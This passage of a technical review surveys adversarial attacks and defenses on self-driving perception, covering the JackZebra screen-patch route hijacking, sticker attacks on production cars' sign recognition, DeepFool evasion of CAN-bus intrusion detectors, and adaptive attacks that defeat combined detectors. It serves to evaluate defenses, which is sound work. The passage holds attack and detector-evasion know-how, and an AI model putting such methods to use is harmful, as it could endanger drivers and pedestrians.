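| NCF | 32.3% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AFM | 87.1% | 46.7% | 17.3% | 40.1% |

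An attack's success rate on recorded images poorly predicts its effect on the road. NCF had the lowest success rate on daytime images, yet it kept the car from making any progress on all ten routes. A stationary car can be a hazard, but one that leaves the road is usually more dangerous. AFM had the highest off-road rate, although FGSM and PGD caused more collisions. With only ten routes, small differences between attacks could be due to chance.

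AFM took about 6.7 seconds to produce each image on a powerful graphics card, which is workable in a simulator but too slow to attack a moving car in real time. The attacker would also have to insert the altered images into the car's camera feed, a form of access that Marchiori and colleagues question. Zeng and colleagues suggest computing patterns in advance and printing them on roadside objects, but they tested AFM only on digital images and without any defenses.

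AFM succeeded much less often without the target model's backbone gradients. When Zeng and colleagues made the attack images using SimLingo and tested them on TransFuser, AFM succeeded 12.8% of the time, compared with 69% to 88% when it had TransFuser's own gradients. That was still the highest success rate of the six attacks transferred from SimLingo to TransFuser.

Transfer from TransFuser to SimLingo looks much better, at 46.7%, but all six attacks scored between 45% and 51%. NCF did better with images made on TransFuser than with those made on SimLingo itself. SimLingo may plan badly on many kinds of disturbed image regardless of the attack, although the two tests may also have used different recordings. A test with random noise could have helped settle this, but Zeng and colleagues don't report one. So their claim that an attacker needs to know only that the target contains a Transformer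 has weak support.

Backbone gradients are also hard to get. No ordinary car outputs them, so the attacker needs the backbone's weights. He can download these if the manufacturer uses a public backbone unchanged. If the manufacturer has tuned the backbone for driving, the public version gives him only approximate gradients. Zeng and colleagues tested exact gradients and gradients from a different driving model, but not approximate gradients from the public version of a tuned backbone, which may be the most realistic case. A manufacturer who starts from a public backbone can't assume the low transfer rate of 12.8% would apply.

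### Steering a car by watching it from outside

JackZebra, an attack by Sun and colleagues, is designed to lead a self-driving car to a destination the attacker chose. The attacker drives in front of the victim's car with a screen on the back of his own. The screen shows patterns, called patches, that make the victim's car steer in a particular direction.

The attacker prepares the patches in advance. Sun and colleagues made one for each of five steering angles: 18 and 6 degrees to the left, straight ahead, and 6 and 18 degrees to the right. For each angle, they solved

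min over δ of [ max over b, s of L(δ, b, s) ]

where δ is the patch, b is a change to the background, s is a change to other inputs such as GPS, and L measures how far the model's planned path is from the one the attacker wants. The formula resembles the one for adversarial training with the roles reversed, since here the attacker trains a patch to withstand the worst conditions on the road.

During the attack, a rear-facing camera shows the attacker where the victim's car is and which way it is heading. If the car is a distance l to one side of the attacker's chosen route and its heading is off by an angle θ, the attacker calculates a steering correction

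−k₁ · l − k₂ · θ

where k₁ and k₂ are fixed numbers. He then displays the patch whose angle is closest. If the car still doesn't turn enough, the next correction is larger. The attacker doesn't need the model's live outputs because he can see their effect on the car. This makes JackZebra a hybrid attack when he has only a similar model, since he uses its gradients to prepare the patches and the real car's behavior to choose among them.

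Sun and colleagues tested JackZebra in CARLA on 13 ordinary routes, with three alternative routes for each. The victim models were SimLingo and TCP, a smaller model that also plans a path from camera images. An attacker who knew the weights diverted the car onto 34 of the 39 alternative routes with each model. Longer diversions were harder. Across both models, 25 of 26 succeeded on routes with one intersection and 20 of 26 on routes with three. Sun and colleagues attribute most failures to simulator crashes, traffic lights that separated the cars, and narrow roads.

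They also tried one route in 14 combinations of weather and light. The victim's car followed the whole diversion in 11 of them. Heavy rain blurred the patch in two of the other three, and a reflection changed its colors in the last. Sun and colleagues don't report a simulated run with a blank screen, which would have shown whether the car in front had an effect even without the patches.

To simulate an attacker without the weights, Sun and colleagues made patches on one version of TCP and used them against two other versions on four routes. The first target followed the whole diversion every time. The second, which had received extra training, followed 100%, 89%, 100% and 79% of the diversion on the four routes. Sun and colleagues summarize the transfer result as 100%, but this is true only of the first target.

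All three versions of TCP use the same type of backbone, so this test resembles an attack using the weights from before a software update. It suggests that an update alone may not provide much protection. The test is much less informative about an attacker with an unrelated model, for whom Zeng and colleagues' cross-model tests are more relevant. Sun and colleagues also assume that an attacker who knows a car's make and model can get its weights, but they give no evidence for this. It may be true of openpilot, but other manufacturers try to keep their weights secret.

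Sun and colleagues tested one defense, local gradient smoothing, which finds areas of an image with unusually sharp changes in brightness and blurs them. On 14 one-intersection routes with TCP, it reduced successful diversions from 13 to 9. In four of the five failed diversions, the victim's car still completed 98% to 99% of the diversion before drifting away from it. The defense added only about 11 milliseconds per frame. Sun and colleagues rejected a type of defense that uses a generative model to clean the image, because it takes about 200 milliseconds per frame and their driving system needs 20 frames a second.

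The patches weren't designed to counter the smoothing, so an adaptive attack might do better than 9 out of 14. But Sun and colleagues didn't test a driving model with strong adversarial training, which might resist the patches better.

The physical test used a model car with a small onboard computer, and a phone displayed the attacker's patches. The car sent its camera images over Wi-Fi to a TCP server. In one indoor setting, the "left" patch turned the wheels an average of 20.5 degrees to the left, and the "right" patch turned them 13.1 degrees to the right. Without a patch, the average was 1.4 degrees to the right. The test shows that a patch on a real screen can steer a small car for several seconds, but not that an attacker could lead a full-size car through traffic, where the car may have other sensors, a map and a passenger who notices the wrong turn.

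### Attacks on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, although the researchers had no access to its model. In a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues examined whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States.

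Wang and colleagues tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs with stickers. They used three published attacks that had transferred between models in earlier physical tests, and computed each one on two public types of object detector. They rebuilt the attacks themselves because none of the original teams had released its code. On the original surrogate models, their versions worked at least about as well as the published ones, so poor copies probably don't explain the later failures.

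Only 2 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. The two successful combinations used attacks with published rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. Transfer between research models was therefore a poor guide to transfer to these cars.

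The 6.67% average still understates the risk to the owner of one particular car, because both successes were against stop signs in that car, and both worked in all three trials. An attacker who bought that car would have found a reliable sticker after trying at most five of the six attacks on stop signs, while an attacker with any of the other three cars would have found no sticker that worked. A private car for testing may therefore be more useful to the hobbyist than a somewhat better surrogate, because it lets him discard the attacks that fail.

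Wang and colleagues think one reason for the failures may be that many cars remember signs. In three of the four cars, the system remembered a sign it had seen for one second, even after the researchers had hidden it for a minute. It forgot the sign only when the car had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a system, the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose there are ten such moments, and a sticker hides the sign with probability 0.8 at each. If the moments are independent, the sticker works throughout with probability

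0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

Averaging over frames would give this attack a success rate of 80%. Wang and colleagues found that some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time when the researchers accounted for the car's memory. This was true even when the attacker had full knowledge of the recognition model, so an attacker with the weights may still be missing an important part of the system.

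Memory can't explain every failed attack. The one car that didn't remember signs also resisted every attack, while the car that missed two of the altered stop signs did remember signs. The manufacturers' networks may have differed too much from the public surrogates for the attacks to transfer. The tests also took place at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, and hiding a sign might be easier at higher speeds, when a car has less time to detect it.

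The memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because the car stores the false sign after a single success. As with repeated transfer attempts, the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. A fake sign with a 10% chance of working at each of ten independent moments works at least once about 65% of the time.

Wang and colleagues didn't test fake signs on the four cars, so the low success rate for hiding signs isn't evidence that the cars would resist fake ones.

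## What tests of defenses on driving systems show

Wang and colleagues couldn't look inside the production cars that resisted most of their stickers, so they couldn't tell whether a defense, the cars' memory for signs or an unusual network stopped the attacks. Researchers have to attack the same model with and without a defense to find out what it contributes. Most of the tests described here used research networks and recorded data.

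### Four defenses for three steering networks

In 2020, Deng and colleagues tested four defenses on three networks that predict a steering angle from a single camera image. The networks were Epoch, which had done well in a competition run by Udacity, an online-education company; DAVE-2, a well-known Nvidia design; and VGG16, an image classifier adapted to output an angle. The researchers trained the networks on 33,805 road images from Udacity and tested them on 5,614. Angles ranged from −1 to 1, and the networks' typical error was about 0.1, roughly half that of a network that always steers straight ahead. An attack succeeded if it changed the predicted angle by more than 0.3.

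Iterative FGSM, the simplest of the white-box attacks tested, takes five gradient steps toward a chosen wrong steering angle. The optimization attack takes up to 100 steps, and the generator attack trains a separate network to produce the change to the image. Both also have universal versions, which look for one change that works on every image. On the undefended networks, iterative FGSM succeeded 36% of the time on average, while the other four attacks averaged 98% and never fell below 91%.

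The attacks had different perturbation budgets, which may explain part of this gap. The generator attack could change a pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77/255. Iterative FGSM could change it by at most about 13/255, even if all five steps went in the same direction.

Attacks computed on one of the three networks mostly failed on the other two. Deng and colleagues tested this with the three attacks that an attacker can prepare in advance. The success rate averaged about 4% across the 18 combinations of attack and networks, and it was below 2% in half of them. The exception was a universal change computed on VGG16, which succeeded on 30.0% of images when used against DAVE-2. The same method succeeded on 2.6% when computed on DAVE-2 and used against VGG16.

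Deng and colleagues suggest that steering networks may fit the same data in different ways, so a change that misleads one has little effect on another, but they didn't test this explanation. The threshold for success may also matter, because a transferred change that moves the angle by 0.25 counts as a failed attack, while any mistake by a classifier counts as a successful one.

Deng and colleagues call these attacks black-box, but all three networks were trained on the same Udacity images, so by some definitions the attacks were gray-box. Sharing training data was not enough to make the attacks transfer well. The researchers concluded that manufacturers should keep their models secret, although the 30% result shows that an attacker who happens to choose a good surrogate can undo much of the benefit.

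### Why retraining failed

In their simple version of adversarial training, they attacked each network, added the resulting images to its training data and trained a new network on the enlarged set. The table shows how often each white-box attack succeeded before and after retraining on examples from that same attack.

| Attack | Epoch | DAVE-2 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 59.2% → 39.3% | 31.8% → 12.0% | 16.2% → 5.8% |
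| Optimization | 91.2% → 90.3% | 99.3% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 100% |
| Optimization, universal | 99.9% → 100% | 99.9% → 100% | 99.9% → 100% |
| Generator | 99.5% → 99.8% | 99.5% → 99.8% | 98.0% → 99.8% |
| Generator, universal | 99.8% → 99.3% | 96.4% → 89.5% | 96.3% → 91.8% |

Retraining clearly helped only against iterative FGSM, the weakest attack, and even then VGG16 may not have learned anything specific to that attack. Iterative FGSM succeeded on 3.1% of images after VGG16 had trained on examples from the generator attack, compared with 5.8% after it had trained on iterative FGSM's own examples.

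The failures probably occurred because training on stored examples teaches a network to resist old changes, while an attacker with the new weights can compute new ones. This is especially easy with a universal attack, since the attacker needs only one new pattern for all the images. Strong adversarial training recomputes the examples as the network learns, so these results don't show how well it would protect a steering network.

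Retraining had mixed effects on ordinary driving images. DAVE-2's typical error rose slightly in all five retraining runs, from 0.106 to between 0.112 and 0.116. VGG16's error fell from 0.091 to 0.079 after training on the generator's examples, perhaps because the extra images helped it generalize.

Deng and colleagues also tried defensive distillation, which smooths a network's gradients by training a new network to imitate the original's outputs and the values in its last hidden layer. On Epoch, the best setting cut the success rate of iterative FGSM from about 60% to about 10%. Distillation also weakened the optimization attack but did little against the universal and generator attacks. This is consistent with gradient masking, though they didn't run the tests that would confirm it.

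### Detecting the attack instead of resisting it

Their other two defenses try to detect an attack. One monitors the car's computer for unusual activity, on the assumption that malware computes the adversarial examples on board. The optimization attack added between 0.10 and 0.24 seconds to each prediction, and both it and iterative FGSM noticeably increased the load on the graphics processor. The generator attack added about 0.005 seconds. The universal attacks took almost no extra time, because the malware only has to add a stored pattern to each image.

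The monitor can detect an attacker who computes gradients inside the car, but not one who computes an attack pattern elsewhere. The three attacks it had trouble detecting are also the three that Deng and colleagues could transfer between networks. A manufacturer who tested the monitor only against attackers computing gradients on board would miss this weakness.

Feature squeezing, the other detector, compares the network's answer for the original image with its answer for a simplified copy. Write s(x) for the copy, which has fewer color levels or replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbors. The detector raises an alarm if

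|f(x) − f(s(x))| > T

A small adversarial change may disappear in the copy, in which case the two steering angles will differ. With T at 0.01, the detector caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged 40% of ordinary images. With T at 0.05, it caught 78% of the attacks and flagged 5% of ordinary images. On a camera taking 30 frames a second, that is three false alarms every two seconds, so the car would need some way to combine evidence from several frames.

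An attacker who knows about feature squeezing can look for a change that survives it. The attacker needs both

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| > 0.3 and |f(x + δ) − f(s(x + δ))| ≤ 0.05

so that the network steers wrongly on both versions of the image. Deng and colleagues knew of an adaptive attack of this kind on image classifiers. They left it out because it took 20 to 30 seconds to alter one handwritten digit, which is too slow to attack a moving car frame by frame. But an attacker who found a universal change of this kind could compute it in advance, so the time per image might not matter. The 78% detection rate therefore applies only to attacks that ignored the detector.

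Deng and colleagues found that a defense can work against one kind of attack and fail against another. They tested all four defenses against white-box attacks only, so their results don't show how a defense performs as the attacker's knowledge changes. Most transferred attacks failed even without a defense, so they would have been a poor test of these defenses.

### Stop signs and the distance to the car ahead

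Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the designers of the stateful detector, compared six defenses on two tasks in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. They used openpilot's driving network to estimate the distance to the car ahead in recorded videos, and YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, to find stop signs in photographs.

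They attacked both systems with random Gaussian noise, which requires no knowledge of the model, and with FGSM and Auto-PGD, which use its gradients. They also used a separate attack designed for each task. CAP-Attack alters the image of the car ahead and adjusts the change from frame to frame. RP2 makes sticker-like changes to a sign that are meant to work at different distances and in different lighting.

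SimBA was the only black-box query attack, and they used it only on stop signs. It picks a random direction, tries a small step each way and keeps a step that lowers the score for the correct class. All the directions are at right angles to one another, so after T steps of size ε the change has an L2 norm of at most

ε√T

A hundred steps therefore produce a change at most ten times as large as a single step.

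The table shows the average error in the predicted distance when the car ahead was less than 20 meters away. Positive numbers mean that the network placed the car ahead too far away, which is more dangerous because the self-driving car may brake too late. The attacks altered only the part of the image that showed the car ahead.

| Defense | Gaussian noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | CAP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
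| None | 0.30 m | 18.34 m | 34.45 m | 29.62 m |
| Median blurring | −0.02 m | 17.60 m | 25.57 m | 25.55 m |
| Fewer color levels | 1.66 m | 19.47 m | 28.87 m | 28.17 m |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 4.51 m | 4.62 m | 5.04 m | 4.73 m |
| Retraining on all four attacks | 0.25 m | 4.17 m | 5.84 m | 4.89 m |
| Reconstruction by a diffusion model | −1.06 m | 6.60 m | 4.98 m | 8.42 m |

Feature squeezing uses two operations, blurring and reducing the number of color levels. When these were used as filters, most of the error from the three gradient attacks remained.

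Randomizing the image looks much better, but it left an error of 4.5 to 5 meters under every attack, including Gaussian noise, which caused an error of only 0.30 meters without a defense. Most of the remaining error therefore probably comes from the defense itself. At distances of 60 to 80 meters, the randomized images made the network place the car ahead 21 to 24 meters too close under every attack. A car with this defense might brake for traffic that is still far away.

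The diffusion model, a generative network that redraws the image, caused a milder version of the same problem. When the car ahead was 60 to 80 meters away, the redrawn images made the driving system's network underestimate the distance by about 4 to 5 meters.

Retraining on a mixture of attacks reduced the errors at short range without slowing the car's computer. Chen and colleagues warn that it made the network less accurate at long range, citing an average error of −43.04 meters under Gaussian noise at 60 to 80 meters. But the same network was off by less than 1.5 meters at that distance under each of the three stronger attacks, so the large error may be a measurement fault.

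The next table shows recall, the share of stop signs that the detector found. Chen and colleagues trained four or five versions of some defended detectors, each version on examples from one attack. The row for contrastive learning therefore gives the range across those versions. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent different versions of the same image similarly.

| Defense | Gaussian noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 | SimBA |
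|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 61.0% | 89.3% | 83.8% | no result in the defense tables |
| Median blurring | 89.9% | 75.0% | 94.8% | 83.6% | not tested |
| Fewer color levels | 62.6% | 63.4% | 88.1% | 83.8% | not tested |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 74.6% | 70.5% | 89.3% | 81.3% | not tested |
| Retraining on four attacks | 96.7% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 89.0% | not tested |
| Contrastive learning | 53.8–66.3% | 52.1–59.2% | 81.7–97.2% | 79.3–100% | 83.5–99.1% |
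| Reconstruction by a diffusion model | 98.0% | 94.0% | 99.3% | 90.0% | 99.3% |

Retraining and the diffusion model had the most consistent results. Neither blurring nor reducing the number of color levels improved recall against RP2, the attack most like a sticker. Every version of the contrastive detector found fewer signs under FGSM than the undefended detector did.

The choice of measure affects the comparison. Chen and colleagues also report mean average precision, which reflects false detections and the detector's confidence as well as missed signs. Retraining on four attacks lowered this score from 95.1% to 87.9% under Auto-PGD and from 89.0% to 82.0% under RP2. A manufacturer worried mainly about missed stop signs would give more weight to recall.

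Without a defense, the detector found 89.3% of signs under Auto-PGD but only 63.1% under Gaussian noise, although Auto-PGD is normally a much stronger attack than random noise. The noise may have been larger, or Auto-PGD may have been poorly suited to an object detector. In either case, a white-box attacker could have used the noise instead, so the Auto-PGD results don't measure the worst that such an attacker could do.

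### What the attacker knew about the defended network

Chen and colleagues made their adversarial examples with FGSM and Auto-PGD, which are white-box attacks, but the attacker may not have had white-box access to the defended network. The researchers appear to have computed the examples on the original network, stored them, and divided them into a set for retraining and a set for testing. If so, the attacker had the original network's weights but not the retrained network's.

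The results of retraining the distance network on Gaussian noise alone support this reading. Its error fell from 34.45 to 7.43 meters under Auto-PGD and from 18.34 to 4.21 meters under FGSM. Any retraining probably changed the network enough for the old examples to lose much of their effect, since it would be surprising if random noise prepared the network this well for an attacker who recomputed the gradients afterward. The poor transfer between the steering networks of Deng and colleagues also supports this explanation.

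The results are still useful, because an attacker may well have only an old copy of a car's network. They suggest that an update can make adversarial examples less effective if the attacker doesn't recompute them. The patches in JackZebra worked much better against other versions of their target, perhaps because their designers had prepared them for varied conditions. Retraining on all four attacks still left an error of almost 6 meters under Auto-PGD, which could make a car 14 meters away appear to be 20 meters away.

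Chen and colleagues report results for SimBA, a black-box attack, with only two of their six defenses, which limits the comparison between white-box and black-box attackers. With the diffusion model, the detector found 99.3% of signs under both SimBA and Auto-PGD, a white-box attack. Their defense tables have no undefended result for SimBA, so they don't show how much the attack reduced detection without the diffusion model. The use of stored examples also suggests that SimBA didn't query the defended detector. If it didn't, the result doesn't show how the defense performs against a query attack.

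Contrastive learning gave less consistent results under SimBA. Three of the four versions tested found at least 98.4% of the signs, but the version trained on RP2 examples found 83.5%, compared with 97.0% of signs in unaltered images. A manufacturer who tested only one of the better versions would have overestimated how well contrastive learning protects against SimBA.

The diffusion model is also too slow. It took one to two seconds to clean an image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 to 28 meters in that time. The simpler filters took about 20 milliseconds. Retraining and contrastive learning add no processing time once the network is in the car.

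### Intrusion detectors at three levels of knowledge

*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) compares white-, gray- and black-box attackers. The defenses it tests monitor a car's CAN bus, the network that carries messages between its onboard computers, and raise an alarm when the content of a message looks abnormal. The bus has no encryption and doesn't check who sent a message, so an attacker who controls one device on it can imitate another.

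The study tested six detectors. Two are autoencoders, which compress messages and try to reconstruct them. The other four predict the next message from the previous 39. Both types give a message a high anomaly score if it differs greatly from the reconstruction or prediction, and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

The attacker starts with harmful messages and alters them until the score falls below that threshold. The study's most effective method, a version of DeepFool, treats the score as if it were a straight line. Write s(x) for the anomaly score of message x and θ for the threshold. Each step is

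xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (1 + η) · [s(xₖ) − θ] · ∇s(xₖ) / ‖∇s(xₖ)‖²

where η is a small extra push. If the score really were linear and η were zero, one step would land exactly on the threshold. The attacker then rounds the result to values that a real message can carry.

The white-box attacker ran this procedure on the detector itself. The gray-box attacker had the same training data but used a different type of detector as a surrogate. The black-box attacker trained a surrogate on a separate part of the recorded traffic. Neither the gray-box nor the black-box attacker queried the target.

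The table shows the share of harmful messages that each detector caught, averaged over seven kinds of harmful message. The first column is an average of the detection rates the study reports for unaltered messages.

| Detector | Unaltered messages | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple autoencoder | 55% | 35% | 52% | 51% |
| CANdito, a larger autoencoder | 76% | 71% | 72% | 73% |
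| Short LSTM predictor | 71% | 47% | 64% | 64% |
| Long LSTM predictor | 69% | 45% | 62% | 62% |
| Short GRU predictor | 71% | 49% | 64% | 64% |
| Long GRU predictor | 71% | 48% | 64% | 64% |

On average, access to the exact model helped the attacker far more than access to the training data. DeepFool lowered the detection rate by 30.9 percentage points when the attacker had full knowledge, and by 10.4 points in both the gray-box and black-box tests. In the wine-quality experiment of Arce and colleagues, by contrast, access to more of the training data helped the attacker a great deal.

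However, the comparison may understate the value of the original training data, because the black-box attacker trained the surrogate on traffic from the same car used to train the target. An attacker who had to record a different car of the same model might do worse.

CANdito had the highest average detection rate at every level of knowledge, and the simple autoencoder had the lowest. A manufacturer who chose a detector by its average white-box result would also have chosen the best one against the other two attackers. This supports the white-box view only modestly, because CANdito was also the best at detecting unaltered messages.

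### Gray-box attacks that beat white-box attacks

Some results differ greatly from the averages. In one set of real attacks, which sent false engine-speed messages to a car, all six detectors caught every unaltered false message. Using DeepFool on the long GRU predictor itself lowered its detection rate by only 1.5 percentage points. But when the attacker used DeepFool on the simple autoencoder and sent the resulting messages to the long GRU predictor, the rate fell from 100% to about 15%. The black-box version of the autoencoder worked equally well as a surrogate.

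A manufacturer who had tested the long GRU predictor only with its own gradients would have concluded that it was nearly immune to this attack. The simple autoencoder was a better guide to the predictor's weaknesses than those gradients were, though the study doesn't explain why. The ordering argument still holds, because a white-box attacker could also have trained the autoencoder.

CANdito's results were similar. None of the white-box attacks lowered its detection rate for false gear messages from 100%, but according to the published table, the gray-box attack that used the simple autoencoder as a surrogate lowered it to 14%. However, the study's text says no surrogate evaded CANdito on this data, so either the text or the table must be wrong.

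In other cases, gray-box attackers with poor information made their messages easier to detect by altering them. A replay attack sends exact copies of earlier, legitimate messages. The simple autoencoder checks one message at a time, so it caught none of the extra replayed messages. After the attackers altered them, it caught up to 4.5%, because some no longer looked like ordinary traffic.

The larger increases are less convincing. One attack gradually reduces a signal to zero. When the attacker altered its messages using CANdito as the surrogate, the share caught by each of the four predictors rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. But the average change to a message was at most about 1% of a signal's range. Such small changes seem unlikely to expose so many messages, and a mismatch between the altered and unaltered messages in the comparison could have produced the same result.

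Results for the same attack, which reduces a signal to zero, suggest that knowing the detector's architecture may help an attacker, at least for some attacks. When the attacker used one of the two strongest methods, three of the surrogates lowered the detection rate by 34 to 42 points for predictors with their own architecture and by about 16 to 22 points for the others. The study nevertheless concludes that a black-box attacker gains no noticeable advantage from a surrogate with the target's architecture if the training data differs.

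The study didn't test any defense for the detectors. It discusses adversarial training but warns that it could cause more false alarms, which are already common. On one type of attack, fewer than a third of the short LSTM predictor's alarms were correct. The study cites a 2021 experiment on another in-vehicle network, where gradient attacks cut a detector's recall to 2% and retraining on adversarial examples restored it to almost 98%. Because retraining failed for the steering networks, it is important to know whether the attacker in the 2021 experiment recomputed the examples on the retrained detector.

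### From a wrong output to a wrong movement

A wrong steering angle has little effect if it lasts for only one frame. Suppose a car's front wheels point in the wrong direction by an angle φ while the car travels a distance d. If the distance between its front and rear axles is w, the car moves sideways by roughly

d² · tan φ / (2w)

For a car at 50 km/h with w equal to 2.7 meters, an error of 3.5° moves the car about 2 millimeters during one frame at 30 frames a second. If the error lasts a full second, the car moves more than 2 meters, enough to leave its lane. An attacker therefore needs a change that keeps working as the view of the road shifts.

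Universal attacks are designed to do this. Zhang and colleagues computed one change for a whole driving video and tested the method on 14 videos of city traffic. On two of their three driving models, it caused average steering errors of 29.2° and 25.6°. It also caused average errors of 11 to 22 km/h in the models' speed control. But the car in a recorded video follows the original route no matter what the model outputs. A real car would turn, the camera would record a different part of the road, and the model might steer back or make a worse mistake.

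Neither Deng and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested defenses in a closed loop, where the model's output moves the car. Deng and colleagues drew the path that a steering error of 0.3 would produce, and it clearly leads the car in the wrong direction, but they assumed that the error would persist. Chen and colleagues measured errors in distance, without a cruise-control system that had to respond to them. A closed-loop test can give different results, as it did for Adversarial Flow Matching.

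In the intrusion-detection study, too, some attacks that succeeded against the detector would have had almost no effect on the car. The altered messages avoided detection only because they had become almost identical to the messages the car would have sent anyway.

Timing also limited the attacker. Computing a new message during the attack takes too long for the CAN bus, so the researchers tried preparing sequences in advance and looking for suitable moments to send them. Such moments were common for two of the 12 message types they examined, and one sequence had nearly 1,800. They were much rarer for the other ten, and a prepared sequence usually worked only if the preceding traffic was almost identical to that in the original attack. The study used only recorded traffic, so it couldn't measure how a car would react to the messages.

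In JackZebra, Sun and colleagues measured how local gradient smoothing changed the routes of simulated cars. This showed that most of the cars the defense saved left the diversion only near its end. A test on recorded images could have counted the corrected frames without showing how late the correction came. The simulated cars used the driving model TCP. A driving model built on a language model, such as SimLingo, might respond differently to the smoothed images.

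Closed-loop tests would also show what a defense does when nobody is attacking. Feature squeezing can flag an image, but it doesn't supply a correct steering angle, so the car has to rely on earlier frames, hand control to the driver or slow down. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the car would have to do this far more often because of false alarms than because of attacks. Randomizing the image could cause a similar problem by making distant cars appear more than 20 meters closer. Depending on the rest of the driving system, the car might then drive slightly more cautiously or brake sharply on an open road.

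## Whether combining defenses closes the gap

No defense in the driving tests stopped every attack, so Deng and colleagues advise manufacturers to use several at once, since an attack that gets past one might fail against another. *ATHENA* (2020) describes an extreme version that combines many weak defenses. Each defense transforms the image differently and passes it to a classifier trained on images transformed the same way. The classifiers then decide the label together, for instance by majority vote. It was hard to find two or three transformations that worked against every attack, but a larger and more varied set could make up for individual weaknesses.

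A vote protects the car only if no single change to the image can fool most of the classifiers. An attacker who knows all of them can search for such a change.

### Three combinations that failed

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, gave an attacker full knowledge of the network and of every defense in front of it. They drew 100 test images from each dataset, kept the ones that the network classified correctly, and looked for small changes in L2 norm that would fool the whole system. They attacked three combinations:

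- Feature squeezing, in its original form, checks the image against two simplified copies, one with fewer color levels and one smoothed. Its designers expected the copies to complement each other, because reducing colors removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few.
- An ensemble of specialists adds 20 networks to an ordinary digit classifier. Each specialist learns only some of the digits, and disagreement among the networks suggests an attack.
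- The last combination joins three detectors from separate research teams and raises an alarm if any of them does.

The table shows the average size of the changes that worked. Each row is comparable only within itself, because the experiments used different networks.

| Combination | Images | No defense | Strongest single part | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
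| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | not applicable | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | just under 0.18 | 0.18 |

The combinations forced the attacker to make larger changes, but He and colleagues judged these changes still too small to matter. A change of 0.18 is well within the L2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10. The 0.601 for feature squeezing is odd, since fooling the combination should be about as hard as fooling its strongest part. The attack on color reduction alone probably failed to find the smallest change, because rounding the colors removes the gradient and the search relied partly on luck.

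To attack the three detectors together, He and colleagues folded them into the classifier. Write F(x)ᵢ for the network's score for class i, and D(x) for the highest output of the three detectors, which is positive if at least one raises an alarm. They added an extra class, "adversarial", with the score

(D(x) + 1) · max over i of F(x)ᵢ

If any detector raises an alarm, the extra class gets the highest score. The attacker can then run an ordinary gradient attack on the enlarged classifier and aim for any wrong class except the extra one.

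They also built examples against one detector at a time and checked whether these fooled the others. One detector examines the image, another examines values from inside the classifier, and the third checks whether the values in the last hidden layer are typical.

| Examples built against | Fooled the image detector | Fooled the inner-value detector | Fooled the typicality detector |
|---|---|---|---|
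| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-value detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Typicality detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The typicality detector added very little to either of the others. This is strong evidence against stacking weak detectors that all examine the same image, at least when the attacker knows about them. An attacker who doesn't know about them may do much worse. In its designers' tests, feature squeezing was 99.74% accurate at separating ordinary images from adversarial ones made without the detector in mind.

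### Two detectors and one attacker

Suppose a car has two detectors. Each catches 78% of attacks and flags 5% of ordinary frames, the rates that Deng and colleagues measured for feature squeezing. If their mistakes are independent and the car responds when either raises an alarm, the rates become

attacks caught: 1 − 0.22² ≈ 95.2%

false alarms: 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

At 30 frames a second, this is about three false alarms a second, twice as many as with one detector. If the car instead required both detectors to agree, it would have one false alarm about every 13 seconds but catch only 61% of attacks.

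The 95.2% figure holds only if the two detectors miss attacks independently. If q is the chance that an attack that evades the first detector also evades the second, the pair catches a fraction 1 − 0.22q of attacks. When q is 1, the pair catches 78%, and the second detector adds only false alarms.

An attacker who knows about the first detector can also raise the 0.22. In tests by He and colleagues, examples built against the inner-value detector always fooled it. They also fooled the typicality detector 92% of the time, though the attacker hadn't tried to, so the two together would have caught only 8%. An attacker who optimizes against both doesn't have to rely on examples built for one detector also fooling the other.

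### Monitoring queries to a robust model

Combining defenses seems more promising if they rely on different assumptions. Blacklight and PIHA both look for similar queries, and running them together didn't stop the best attack Feng and colleagues tried. Adversarial training depends on the attacker's change staying within a budget, whereas query monitoring depends on the attacker having to send many queries to a service the defender controls.

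These two defenses could strengthen each other. A robust network forces a query attack to continue for longer, which gives the monitor more chances to notice it. Suppose an attack needs 1,000 queries against an ordinary network and 7,000 against a robust one, and the monitor independently catches each query with probability 0.001. The attacker finishes unnoticed with probability

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 against the ordinary network

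0.999⁷⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009 against the robust network

A sevenfold difference is realistic. Suya and colleagues found a difference of about that size for NES on CIFAR-10, although their attacks on the two networks had different goals.

Combining the defenses adds protection against attackers who rely on queries, including hybrid attackers whose first transfer attack fails. But it protects no better than the robust network alone if a transfer attack works on the first attempt, or if the attacker can test on a private copy of the model or an offline car.

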